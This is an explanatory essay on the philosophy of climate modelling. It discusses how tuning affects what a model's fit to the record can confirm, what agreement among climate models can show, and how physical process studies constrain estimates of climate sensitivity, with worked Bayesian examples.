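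The rules of probability forbid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has already moved from even odds to 6 to 1 because of the temperature record cannot multiply by six again to get 36 to 1. This is easy to do by accident, since modellers who know how much the world has warmed may have chosen their "equally likely" settings with that in mind. Steele and Werndl propose estimating what the odds would have been if nobody had known the record, though they admit it's unclear how to do this.

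Comparing A with B also does not show whether either model is any good. To judge that, scientists would need to estimate how probable the record would be if the right model were one nobody has thought of, a possibility Steele and Werndl call the catch-all. Without even a rough estimate, scientists cannot say whether the record should raise their overall confidence in A.

The argument is correct, but readers of a typical hindcast can't use it, because they don't know what share of the possible settings fit the record, the "six out of ten". Large models take so much computing time that, according to Hourdin and colleagues, even the best-equipped centres struggle to try enough settings. A centre usually publishes one tuned version. Without a record of the failures, outsiders can't tell whether the model fitted with almost any settings or only with a lucky combination.

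### Why untuned success may count for more

In *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, Frisch (2014) defends a weaker form of the rule, on which a match without tuning is better evidence than a match achieved by tuning. He argues that some of a model's virtues are hard to detect directly and that successful prediction can reveal them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his later work, the most important of these virtues is that the model represents the key processes accurately. He thinks success without tuning would have no special advantage if scientists were already confident of that.

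Suppose, for illustration, that a model with sound processes has a 60% chance of matching the record without tuning, and a model with faulty processes has a 10% chance. An untuned match then favours sound processes by 6 to 1. If tuning raises the chances to 95% and 80%, a match favours sound processes by only about 1.2 to 1.

This is Bayesian reasoning too, and Frisch offers a Bayesian version of his own thesis. Steele and Werndl consider models whose settings, and the probability of each, are known in advance. In that case, it makes no difference whether anyone tuned the model. Frisch considers scientists who cannot tell whether a model has the processes right, and for them the absence of tuning is useful information. The two views conflict over what weakens a tuned match as evidence. Steele and Werndl blame other problems, such as counting evidence twice or relying on irrelevant data, and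 deny that separate test data would fix them. Frisch argues that tuning itself weakens the evidence in climate modelling, because it makes it easier for a model with the wrong processes to match the data.

Hourdin and colleagues report a case that supports Frisch. CM3, a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States, warmed too little over the twentieth century because its aerosols cooled the planet strongly through their effect on clouds. After finishing the model, researchers found that they could get more realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size. But the size they needed was smaller than observations support, so the adjustment made the model's account of rain worse.

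Werndl (2015), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, accepts that some statistical methods uphold part of the old rule. One is cross-validation, in which a researcher leaves out some of the data, tunes the model on the rest, predicts the missing part, and then repeats this with other parts left out. This works well when there are many separate cases, but the global warming record is a single case. Its decades share the same slowly rising forcing, so the decades used for tuning already contain much of the information about those left out.

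### Testing whether a model is good enough

Modellers know that no climate model is true in every detail. The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that scientists can confirm a model's adequacy for a particular purpose, rather than the model itself. Steele and Werndl give the example of a hypothesis that a certain model, given certain starting conditions and a stated emissions path, can predict the change in average surface temperature over the next fifty years to within half a degree. Such a hypothesis specifies the variable, the period and the tolerable error, so it meets Pielke's demand that scientists say what would contradict their models.

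A dataset or model may be adequate for one purpose but not for another. In a 2024 book, *Climate Science*, Parker illustrates this with a record of global temperature since 1880. The margins of error for different years overlap too much to rank every year from hottest to coldest. But the margins for 2000 and 2015 are far enough apart to show that 2015 was hotter, provided that the researchers who calculated them did not seriously understate the uncertainty. Similarly, the IPCC had very high confidence in 2021 that climate models' errors in reproducing past global temperatures were small enough for detecting human-caused warming and identifying its causes. This does not show that the models are accurate enough to plan a region's water supply in 2080.

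The purpose also determines which observations are relevant. Past changes in rainfall help to test a projection of temperature only if scientists understand how the two are connected. In many regions, errors in the temperatures that models simulate reach several degrees, more than the world has warmed since 1850. If an error stays constant, it cancels when modellers subtract an earlier temperature from a later one, and the projected change can still be right. David Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that the errors are more serious, because they show that the models omit processes that could become important in a warmer climate.

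### Whether past fit carries over to a warmer world

Steele and Werndl describe an extreme case in which every hypothesis about the future is compatible with the same range of pasts. The temperature record is then equally probable under each hypothesis, so the Bayes factor is 1, and scientists cannot use the record to tune or confirm models for predicting the future. Holding back some of the data for testing would not help, because all of it would be irrelevant. Stainforth and colleagues come close to this view, holding that projections concern a state of the climate that nobody has experienced. Other climate scientists, including Knutti, have used past warming to narrow the range of projected warming.

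The extreme view seems too strong for global temperature over the next few decades, because greenhouse gases will trap heat by the same physics as before. It is more plausible for large warming, in which clouds and ice may behave differently. A tuned setting may offset another error at today's temperatures but not in a warmer climate. In the Hamburg model, the change to the mixing in shallow clouds greatly lowered the sensitivity and, according to Mauritsen and Roeckner, did not compromise other aspects of the model. Those other aspects therefore gave the modellers little help in deciding which sensitivity was right.

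To judge a model's projections by its past success, scientists must know which kinds of past success go with accurate projections. The philosopher Joel Katzav argued in 2014 that they will often have to find this out from climate models, which begs the question. For example, Gyuleva and colleagues relied on the relationship across models between past warming and the transient climate response (TCR). If all the models misrepresent some cloud process, that relationship may be wrong, and a model that matches past warming perfectly could still have the wrong TCR.

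The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* raises a similar worry about internal variability, because the models used to estimate it disagree about its size.

Katzav's worry is most serious when the models are the only reason to believe in a relationship. It is less serious if physicists can explain why the relationship should hold, or if someone can test it with measurements that weren't used to build the models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christoph Baumberger, Reto Knutti and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn argued in 2017 that scientists should consider a model's fit with observations together with independent support for its components and the agreement of its results with those of other models. Each kind of evidence has limitations that the others can partly make up for.

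Someone who judged the American model with the rain problem by the temperature record alone would prefer the version with smaller droplets. Cloud measurements would also show them that this version matched past warming more closely only because of a doubtful setting. Combining the evidence still does not guarantee the right answer, since every model might omit a process that no one has measured.

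### Tests on past climates

The thermometer record covers a little over 1 °C of warming, but the Earth's climate has changed much more in the past. Ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe about 20,000 years ago, during the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age. The Pliocene, about three million years ago, was warmer than today. Hourdin and colleagues suggest building models with unusually high or low sensitivity, tuning them all to match twentieth-century warming, and then running them under the conditions of periods like these. Mauritsen and Roeckner make a similar proposal.

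An ice age could help distinguish the two invented models that both warmed by 0.8 °C. Suppose that ice sheets and lower greenhouse gas concentrations imposed a forcing of −6 W/m² for long enough that the ocean finished adjusting. The less sensitive model, with λ = 1.7, would cool by 3.5 °C and the more sensitive one, with λ = 0.7, by 8.6 °C. There were no industrial aerosols to obscure the difference. An estimate of the real cooling could show that at least one of the models was wrong, even if the estimate had an error of a degree or two.

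Scientists have to infer ice-age temperatures, however, from proxies such as the chemistry of ancient ice and fossil shells. They calibrate many of these against modern thermometer readings, but conditions in the distant past may have affected the proxies differently. Ice cores come only from cold places, and some proxies are too coarse to separate one century from the next. The forcing is uncertain too. The calculation above also assumes that λ is the same in an ice age as in a warmer future, which may be false, since clouds and ice could respond differently in a colder world. A warm period such as the Pliocene partly avoids this problem, but it is much older.

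Stainforth and colleagues raised a further objection, also about tuning. They concluded that data on past climates cannot confirm the models, because modellers already know roughly what those climates were like and this knowledge has guided how they represent slow processes. Steele and Werndl's argument implies that this conclusion goes too far, because evidence that guided a model's development can still favour it over a rival. But a modeller who adjusted a model's clouds until it reproduced the ice age could not present the match as an independent success.

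## What agreement among models can show

Climate scientists often trust a result more when several models agree on it. The philosopher Zachary Pirtle and two colleagues surveyed six leading climate journals and found 118 articles whose authors drew confidence from such agreement (cited in Lloyd 2015, *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*). Philosophers call a result robust if it holds across models that differ in their assumptions. They disagree about whether robustness is a reason to believe the result, since models can agree because they share a mistake.

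### Levins and his critics

The ecologist Richard Levins made the classic case for this idea in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every model of a population leaves things out, so some of its assumptions are false. A biologist with only one model cannot tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the false assumptions. Levins proposed building several models that simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

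The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that if one of the models is true, anything they all imply is true, but modellers rarely know whether one is. If all the models are false, as Levins admitted, it is unclear why something they all imply should be true. For example, three models of a herd that all leave out disease might predict that it will keep growing, however much they differ in other ways. They also pointed out that comparing models with one another involves no observation of nature, so robustness would have to confirm a claim without any data, which they did not believe was possible.

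Levins replied the same year that the data enter through the models' assumptions. He divided a set of models into a constant part that they all share and a variable part that differs between them. The more of the plausible range the variable part covers, the stronger the case that the shared result depends only on the constant part. Whether the result is true then depends on whether the constant part is true, which biologists have to find out by observation and experiment. In the herd example, the assumption that there is no disease belongs to the constant part, so varying the other assumptions would not expose the mistake.

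### A shared core with evidence of its own

Lloyd, who defended complex empiricism in the dispute over satellite data, has developed Levins's reply into an argument about climate models. It runs as follows:

1. The models share a "causal core", the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit heat. They differ in other respects, such as their formulas for clouds and for mixing in the ocean.
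2. The core has support from outside climate modelling. John Tyndall's laboratory experiments in the mid-nineteenth century established that carbon dioxide and some other gases absorb heat.
3. Each of the differing formulas has some evidence behind it too, for example measurements of moisture and droplet size in clouds, though not enough to show which formula is best.
4. Whichever of these formulas modellers combine with the core, they get warming much like the warming that thermometers recorded.

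Lloyd concludes that we should be more confident that greenhouse gases caused at least part of the warming. She treats each model as an experiment that tests the core combined with different formulas. This answers the objection that robustness involves no data, because there are data about the core, those formulas and the result.

Her main example comes from the IPCC's 2007 report, which showed 58 runs of 14 models that included greenhouse gases. Their average closely followed the observed rise of about 0.8 °C over the twentieth century. The report also showed 19 runs of five models that included only natural influences, such as volcanoes and the sun. Those runs also agreed with one another, but their temperatures were too low. The support for the first group therefore came from its match with observations as well as the agreement among its runs. The pattern of warming across the globe and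 with height in the atmosphere also differed from what the sun or internal variability would produce.

The models' fit with the temperature record is less impressive than it looks because, as Kiehl found, models with high sensitivity tended to have a smaller total forcing. Lloyd includes differences in forcing among the variations across which the result holds. If some of those differences offset differences in sensitivity, they helped to produce the agreement. This weakens the evidence for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases more than the evidence that it responds at all, since the models without greenhouse gases did not fit the record.

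According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katzav raised a different objection in 2013. He argued that the claim that humans caused more than half of the warming since 1950 had not passed a severe test, roughly one that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. One of his reasons was that scientists had not sufficiently probed the size of internal variability, which they estimate largely from models. The IPCC reported in 2013 that it would still detect a change beyond internal variability if that variability were three times as large as the models suggest. This supports the conclusion that something besides internal variability was at work, but it does not by itself settle how much of the warming people caused.

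Lloyd confines her argument to explaining warming that has already happened. She compares it with measles. Exposure to the virus explains every case, but it is a poor guide to who will fall ill, because many people who are exposed do not. Similarly, a scientist can be right about the cause of past warming and still be unable to say how much will follow. There are no observations of the future to check step 4 against, so anyone who relies on agreement among models about future warming needs another argument.

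### Three models that agree

Consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether a region will become drier, and suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand. Three models each give the right answer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. If they agree, one of these two things has happened, so the chance that they are right is

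0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 93%.

Suppose instead that the three models make all the same errors. They will always agree, and they will be right 70% of the time, which is no better than one model alone.

Real models presumably lie between these extremes. As a simple illustration, suppose there is some chance that the models all share their errors on a given question, and that otherwise their errors are independent. The table gives the chance that a unanimous answer is right.

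| Chance that the models share all their errors | Three models agree | Ten models agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 87% | 76% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

In the second row, agreement among ten models is less trustworthy than agreement among three. Ten independent models that are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous less than 3% of the time, so if all ten agree, they are probably not independent. Dependence among real models is a matter of degree, but the example shows that even a small chance of a common error can matter more than the number of models.

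### How closely the models are related

Building a global climate model from scratch takes a wide range of expertise, so most centres extend the models they already have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of the code may be decades old, and models at different centres sometimes share code. In 2013 Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman traced these relationships and concluded that most CMIP5 models were closely tied to their predecessors and that some also shared code and ideas with other models. In 2023 Peter Kuma and colleagues used published descriptions to reconstruct the ancestry of more than 160 models and sorted them into about a dozen families. Models in the same family often had similar climate sensitivities.

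Nobody chose the models in CMIP to cover the range of reasonable designs. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, explain that such a collection, which statisticians call an "ensemble of opportunity", is not a random sample. Some centres contribute several models, so a large group of related models can skew an average or a fitted line towards their own results. The lack of random sampling is also a problem for Lloyd, who treats the models in her argument as randomly chosen, although she acknowledges that modellers assemble these collections for convenience.

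Removing duplicates would not remove the errors that all models share. Sansom and colleagues point out that all modellers draw on the same limited knowledge of the Earth and face similar limits on computing, so some errors will be common to every model. Even models with no code in common can share an error through their input data. The CMIP5 centres, for example, all used the same faulty forcings after 2005, which helped to make nearly all their runs too warm during the slowdown.

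Shared code is harmless, however, where the code is right. Every model in Lloyd's argument must contain the physics of greenhouse gases, and adding a model that got that physics wrong would not make the set more informative. Lloyd also notes that small differences in a formula can lead to large differences in a model's climate, because feedbacks amplify them. A list of common ancestors therefore shows where models could share a mistake, but scientists still have to determine whether the shared part matters for the result in question.

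### Parker's test

In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked when agreement among models would justify confidence in a projection. She focused on hypotheses that scientists want to investigate further and do not already consider very likely or very unlikely. That excludes the claim that more greenhouse gas will warm the planet, which scientists accepted on other grounds.

One sufficient condition is that the ensemble probably contains at least one model that is right about the question at hand. If all the models then agree, their shared answer is probably right. This fixes the weak point that Orzack and Sober found, because no model has to be true in every detail.

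The condition has to hold for the cases in which the models agree. In the example above, at least one of the three independent models is right 97% of the time, but that figure includes the cases in which they disagree, when one of them is bound to be right. When they agree, they are right 93% of the time, or 70% if they share all their errors.

A long record of correct answers to similar questions would help show that an ensemble meets the condition, but no such record exists for changes over several decades under much higher greenhouse gas concentrations. A set of models designed to cover every plausible way of representing the climate would also help, but the CMIP ensembles are not designed that way. Parker considered other arguments too, including one that agreement should at least increase scientists' confidence in a hypothesis substantially, even if it does not make the hypothesis likely.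 She called her findings "disappointing" because none of the arguments she examined justified that inference for today's models.

She concludes that we can't say how likely the agreed projections are to be true from agreement alone, which doesn't mean they are probably false. A scientist who has other evidence about how reliable the models are on a particular question can still use that evidence.

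### Ruling out other explanations

In 2018 the philosopher Jonah Schupbach asked what could explain the agreement among sources of evidence, rather than whether the sources are independent. A new source that agrees with the old ones adds support if it rules out a rival explanation, meaning that we would have expected a different result if the rival were correct.

The discovery of Brownian motion illustrates this. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water. Perhaps they were alive. Looking at pollen from any number of plants would not have tested that explanation. Brown tried powdered glass and rock, and these jiggled too, which ruled out life as the cause.

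We can put the same reasoning into numbers. Suppose several models agree that a region will become drier. We think there is a 60% chance that it really will, a 30% chance that the projected drying comes from a faulty cloud formula the models share, and a 10% chance that it comes from their coarse grids. A new model with a different cloud formula also shows drying. The probability of this result was 90% if the region really will dry or if the grid is to blame, but only 20% if the old cloud formula is. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the region will dry rises from 60% to 78%. Suppose a further model with both the new formula and a finer grid also shows drying. If the probability of that result was again 90% if the region really will dry, but only 20% if either the old formula or the coarse grid is to blame, the chance rises to 94%. If the first new model had instead used the old formula and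 the old grid, the chance would have stayed at 60%, because drying would have been equally likely under all three explanations.

In *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, Winsberg (2021) argues that this explanatory account is the best way to understand varied evidence in climate science. He had already used it in a 2018 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held there that the confidence a robust finding deserves differs from case to case, and that much of the support comes from evidence outside the models. We should expect this on Schupbach's account. If every model represents clouds in a similar way, evidence from an ice age can help to rule out a shared error about clouds in a way that another such model cannot.

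Parker uses Schupbach's account herself, but for measurements of past warming. Critics suspected that the official estimates of warming depended on which stations the research centres used and how they corrected the readings. Berkeley Earth, a non-governmental organisation, then analysed a much larger set of stations with a different correction method and found the same warming. If the critics had been right, its result should have been different.

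For projections, Parker proposed in her 2024 book *Climate Science* that the reasoning is closer to a vote. She bases this on jury theorems. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the oldest of them in the eighteenth century, showing that if each juror is right more often than not, and the jurors err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. With three jurors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time.

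The two accounts lead to different advice. On the voting account, scientists should find out how reliable each model is and how far the models' errors overlap, which brings back the difficulties Parker raised in 2011. On the explanatory account, they should identify a shared assumption that might be producing the agreement and find or build a model without it. This is more manageable, but it only works for assumptions that someone has thought of, and some assumptions cannot simply be replaced, such as those about a process that no one knows how to represent. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, also questions whether Schupbach's account, which suits experiments and observations well, extends to agreement among models.

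### Yes-or-no questions

Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks that philosophers have blamed the wrong thing. Most of them hold that agreement among climate models proves little because the models are not independent enough. Dethier replies that very little independence is necessary, at least when the question has two answers that exclude each other. For such a question,

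odds after agreement = odds before × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ × D.

Here R₁ is how many times more likely the first model is to give the answer if the answer is true than if it is false, and so on for the other models. D corrects for dependence among the models. It equals 1 if they are independent, and is less than 1 if dependence raises the chance of agreement more when the answer is false than when it is true.

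Each of the three models in the earlier example is right 70% of the time, so each R is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If the models are independent, multiplying the three Rs gives odds of about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93%. If they share all their errors, D is about 0.18, which reduces the odds to about 2.3 to 1, or 70%.

Agreement counts in favour of an answer as long as the product of all these numbers exceeds 1. Dethier argues that this is a modest demand. An R below 1 would mean that a model is worse than a coin toss, and its answer would be a reason to believe the opposite. Leaving out or simplifying a process makes a model less precise, but does not usually make it that bad. Modellers also test their models so thoroughly that they would probably have noticed such a failure.

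There are exceptions. Suppose we knew that every model omitted a process that would add 3 °C to climate sensitivity. If the models all gave 2 °C, we should conclude that the true value was about 5 °C, outside the models' range. Dethier notes that regional modelling has produced such cases. For example, Clemens Schwingshackl and colleagues reported in 2019 that regional models underestimate future warming because they leave out how plants respond to extra carbon dioxide. With more carbon dioxide in the air, plants open their pores less and release less water, so the land cools less by evaporation.

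To show that agreement can have a large effect, Dethier imagines ten models that are each only 1.5 times as likely to give an answer if it is true as if it is false. If the models were independent, their agreement would favour the answer by about 58 to 1. Dethier sets D at one fifth to allow for their being related, which reduces this to about 12 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should then be more than 90% confident in the answer.

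Dethier calls these assumptions pessimistic, but the value of D is not pessimistic. If the ten models shared all their errors, D would be about 1/38 and the odds would be only 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Agreement would still favour the answer, as Dethier claims, but hardly more than a single model does. How much ten real models add depends on where D lies between 1/38 and 1, and nobody has measured D for the climate of 2100. As evidence that D is not near 1/38, Dethier notes that models tend to err in different ways, so a large error usually comes with a large spread. The tropical troposphere is a reason not to rely on this too much, since many models share the error of warming too fast there.

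According to Dethier, Parker replies that she argued for suspending judgement because the value of the models' results as evidence is largely unknown. She says she never claimed that the results count against the conclusions they point to. Dethier answers that a reasonable person may suspend judgement but doesn't have to. By this point they disagree mostly about how cautious to be when a model has passed many tests, but none on the question that matters.

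Dethier agrees with Parker about most questions at the frontier of research, because those questions have more than two possible answers. If every model puts climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, then every model also puts it between 1 and 5 °C, and between −100 and 100 °C. Since the models agree on all three ranges, their agreement is no reason to prefer the narrowest. To choose between the ranges, scientists have to analyze statistically how the results are distributed within them, and it is disputed whether the spread of an ensemble can be treated as a probability.

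Physicists have used agreement among methods to settle the value of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin measured it by thirteen different methods. He could say roughly how far off each method might be, so he could identify a range of values compatible with all of them. Dethier points out that climate scientists cannot set such limits on the error of each model. When the IPCC judged in 2013 that climate sensitivity was likely to lie between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, it combined several kinds of evidence rather than simply taking the models' range of 2.1 to 4.7 °C.

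### Robust and fragile projections

The finding that greenhouse gases will warm the planet substantially is as robust as any in climate science. Models have agreed on it for generations, from one-line energy calculations to the largest programs. It does not depend on a shared cloud formula, because the simplest models barely represent clouds. The claim that people caused most of the recent warming is similarly robust. The climate scientists Gabriele Hegerl and Francis Zwiers, whom Lloyd quotes, wrote in 2011 that it holds for very simple and very complex models, for different statistical methods, and even for some methods that use no climate models.

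Another robust result is that high emissions lead to much more warming than low ones. According to Parker, in 2021 the IPCC gave very likely ranges for warming by 2081 to 2100, compared with 1995 to 2014, of 0.2 to 1.0 °C with very low emissions and 2.4 to 4.8 °C with very high emissions. The ranges are far enough apart that a government can conclude that emissions matter, wherever in each range the true value lies. The exact warming on either path is not robust. The top of the high range is twice the bottom, and the IPCC arrived at these ranges only after giving less weight to some of the high-sensitivity models.

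Climate models agree on whether rainfall will increase or decrease in some places but not in others. Power and colleagues (2012) followed the IPCC's convention for maps of projected rainfall, shading areas where at least 66% of 24 models agreed on the direction of change and adding dots where at least 90% did. Some regions had no clear agreement, often near the boundary between an area the models agreed would become wetter and one they agreed would become drier.

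Dots are much stronger evidence than shading that models agree for some reason other than chance. If 24 independent models chose "wetter" or "drier" by tossing coins, 16 or more would agree, enough for shading, in about 15% of places. At least 22 would agree, enough for dots, in fewer than one place in 25,000. If the 24 models were really 12 pairs of near-copies, coin tosses would produce shading in 39% of places and dots in about one place in 160. Dots would then still be some evidence of more than chance, but shading would be very little.

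Models that disagree about the direction of a change can still be informative if they agree that it will be small. If rainfall in a region will hardly change, internal variability will make about half of the runs slightly wetter and half slightly drier. For a water company, knowing that the change will be small may be enough. If some models show a large increase and others a large decrease, the company learns only that it should prepare for both.

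Even unanimous agreement among global climate models would be a poor guide to rainfall in a single valley. Their grid points are about 100 km apart, so they all smooth out the mountains that determine where the rain falls, and another model with the same grid spacing could not reveal the error.

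## Confidence that rests on known physical processes

Scientists expected greenhouse gases to warm the planet long before climate models existed. Carbon dioxide lets most sunlight through but absorbs some of the infrared radiation, or heat, that the ground and the air give off. As the gas accumulates, heat escapes to space from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The planet then loses less energy than it absorbs, and warms until the two balance again.

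In 1896 Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 5 to 6 °C. That is higher than most estimates today, partly because his absorption data were crude. By the mid-twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the oceanographer Roger Revelle and colleagues thought that the added carbon dioxide might change the climate measurably by 2000. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published a more complete calculation for a single column of air, with no winds, oceans or geography. Doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 1.3 °C if the amount of water vapour stayed the same, and by about 2.4 °C if it increased with the temperature.

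### Adding up the feedbacks

Climate sensitivity is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide (F) divided by the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming (λ). In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) estimated both numbers piece by piece.

The forcing is easier to estimate because physicists know precisely which wavelengths carbon dioxide absorbs. Absorption alone accounts for 2.9 W/m². The stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, cools within months and sends less heat to space, which adds 0.9. Quick changes in clouds and elsewhere add about 0.2, and scientists need global climate models only for this last part. The total is 4.0 W/m², with a standard deviation of 0.3.

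To estimate λ, start with the fact that warm bodies radiate more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a 1% rise in temperature brings about 4% more radiation. The Earth gives off about 240 W/m² and its surface averages 288 kelvin (15 °C), so each degree of warming should add roughly

4 × 240 / 288 ≈ 3.3 W/m².

More careful calculations give 3.2. If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would therefore warm the planet by 4.0 / 3.2, or about 1.3 °C. But warming also changes water vapour, ice and clouds, and on balance these changes, called feedbacks, reduce the extra heat that escapes. We can add the feedbacks one at a time, using the central estimates of Sherwood and colleagues.

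| Processes included | λ (W/m² per °C) | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation from a warmer planet | 3.20 | 1.3 °C |
| … and water vapour, with the change in temperature at different heights | 2.05 | 2.0 °C |
| … and melting snow and ice | 1.75 | 2.3 °C |
| … and clouds | 1.30 | 3.1 °C |

The cloud feedback is less than half the size of the water vapour feedback (0.45 against 1.15), but it adds slightly more warming because λ is already small when we include it.

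### Why water vapour is easier than clouds

Water vapour is a greenhouse gas, and air can hold about 7% more of it for each degree of warming. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum, changes little as the world warms. Basic thermodynamics, global models and observations of seasonal, year-to-year and longer-term changes all support this.

The extra warming of the tropical troposphere partly offsets the effect of water vapour, because warmer air radiates more heat to space. Models disagree about the size of each effect, but models in which one is strong tend to have a strong version of the other, so the sum varies much less. Sherwood and colleagues estimate the sum at 1.15 W/m² per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

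Clouds reflect sunlight and also trap heat, and the balance depends on their height, thickness and area. The standard deviation of the total cloud feedback is 0.33. Moving the water vapour estimate by one standard deviation either way changes the sensitivity from 3.1 °C to 2.8 or 3.5 °C. Doing the same with the cloud estimate changes it to 2.5 or 4.1 °C.

The cloud range extends further upwards than downwards because λ is in the denominator. Lowering the sensitivity from 3.1 to 2.1 °C would require an overlooked process that lets out an extra 0.6 W/m² per degree, but one half that size, acting in the other direction, would raise it to 4.1 °C. Uncertainty about clouds is therefore a poor reason to expect little warming.

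Sherwood and colleagues divided the cloud feedback into six parts, some much better understood than others. High clouds, for example, rise as the air warms, and their tops stay at nearly the same temperature, so they emit little more heat to space even as the surface warms. Theory, satellite observations, detailed cloud simulations and global models all support this account.

Low clouds over tropical oceans are harder to assess because global models disagree widely about them. Sherwood and colleagues relied instead on satellite observations and on simulations with a grid of about ten metres, fine enough to follow the air motions that form a cloud. Both indicate that warming reduces these clouds, letting more sunlight reach the sea. The observations gave an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.11, which the researchers raised to 0.16 by judgement. The estimate still depends on global models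 for the future winds and temperatures around the clouds.

Sherwood and colleagues also considered a process that would reduce warming. In 2001 the atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen, a critic of mainstream climate projections, and colleagues proposed that the broad, high clouds around tropical storms shrink as the climate warms and let more heat escape, like an opening iris. Sherwood and colleagues did not trust global models on this question, so they used satellite data. They estimated that the process does reduce warming, but that it is about a tenth as strong as Lindzen's group had once suggested, with a margin of error that reaches zero.

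A list of known feedbacks could still leave out an important one. To check for this, researchers compare year-to-year changes in global temperature with satellite measurements of the heat entering and leaving the planet, which include the effects of every kind of cloud. The studies that Sherwood and colleagues considered most reliable put λ between 1.13 and 1.25, close to their own 1.30. But the check is weak, since one analysis gave 1.18 for 2001 to 2013 and only 0.27 with two more years of data.

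### Combining three kinds of evidence

Sherwood and colleagues estimated from process studies alone that climate sensitivity has a two-in-three chance of lying between 2.3 and 4.6 °C. They then used Bayes's rule to combine this estimate with evidence from the warming since the nineteenth century and from past climates. Evidence that leaves a wide range on its own can still narrow the combined range. For example, if one source shows that the sensitivity is above 3 °C and another shows that it is below 4 °C, it must lie between 3 and 4 °C.

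The combined evidence gave a two-in-three chance that the true value lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. An American panel had proposed a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1979, and the IPCC still gave that range in 2013. Under other plausible assumptions, the new range widened to 2.3 to 4.5 °C, which RealClimate noted was only slightly narrower than the 2.0 to 4.5 °C in the IPCC's 2007 report.

Part of the method resembles Popper's. *Assembling the climate story*, a review of such methods, describes how researchers write out what would have to be true for the sensitivity to be very high or very low, then look for evidence that refutes it. A sensitivity below 2 °C would require λ to be above 2.0 rather than near 1.3, and would also require an explanation of why the planet warmed so much in the past century and cooled so much in the last ice age. Sherwood and colleagues found such a low value hard to reconcile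 with any of the three kinds of evidence. The case against values above 4.5 °C depends more on evidence from the ice age.

The range narrowed even though the sensitivities of CMIP6 models are more spread out than those of CMIP5, as *A network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* points out. However, Sherwood and colleagues used global models to help interpret all three kinds of evidence, so an error in the models could affect all three. They tested how much the range changed if the evidence was less independent than they had assumed, or if they dropped one kind, but they acknowledged that some of these judgements are unavoidably subjective.

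Later challenges concern the geographical pattern of temperature. Between 1980 and 2015, the western tropical Pacific warmed markedly while the east hardly warmed. This favoured low clouds in the east, which reflected more sunlight and slowed global warming. The same forcing could cause more warming under a different pattern. Sherwood and colleagues allowed for this when they used the modern record, but made no such correction for the ice age because they lacked reliable maps of its temperatures.

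Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, made that correction. Ice sheets had concentrated the ice age's cooling at higher latitudes, where feedbacks amplify it more, which made the climate look more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. After combining the corrected estimate with other evidence, they found a two-in-three chance that sensitivity lies between 2.4 and 3.5 °C. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, reached a similar conclusion from the share of ice in the world's clouds, which affects sensitivity because ice turns into more reflective droplets as a cloud warms. But a 2026 analysis by Gyuleva and colleagues, based on recent temperatures and satellite radiation measurements, pointed to stronger warming than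 the IPCC had estimated. The low values that would make climate change a minor problem remain hard to defend, while the upper limit is still in dispute.

### A warmer surface and a cooler stratosphere

Models project extra warming in the tropical troposphere whatever heats the surface, so that pattern cannot show what caused the warming. The stratosphere is more informative. It gains heat mainly when ozone absorbs sunlight and loses it mainly when carbon dioxide radiates it away. Adding carbon dioxide should therefore cool the stratosphere while warming the surface, whereas a brighter sun should warm both.

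Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 calculation showed this cooling more than a decade before continuous satellite records of atmospheric temperature began. The prediction was risky in Popper's sense because someone extending the surface trend would not have expected the air far above to cool, and warming there would have counted heavily against the theory.

Satellites and weather balloons later confirmed the cooling. In 2023 Benjamin Santer and colleagues extended the comparison to the middle and upper stratosphere, between about 25 and 50 km, which had cooled by 1 to 2 °C between 1986 and 2022. Including this layer increased the signal-to-noise ratio of the human influence about fivefold, because internal variability there is small and tends to warm some regions while cooling others.

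Some of the stratospheric cooling came from ozone loss, mostly due to CFCs, so carbon dioxide did not cause all of it. But neither cause is natural, and a brighter sun would have warmed the stratosphere.

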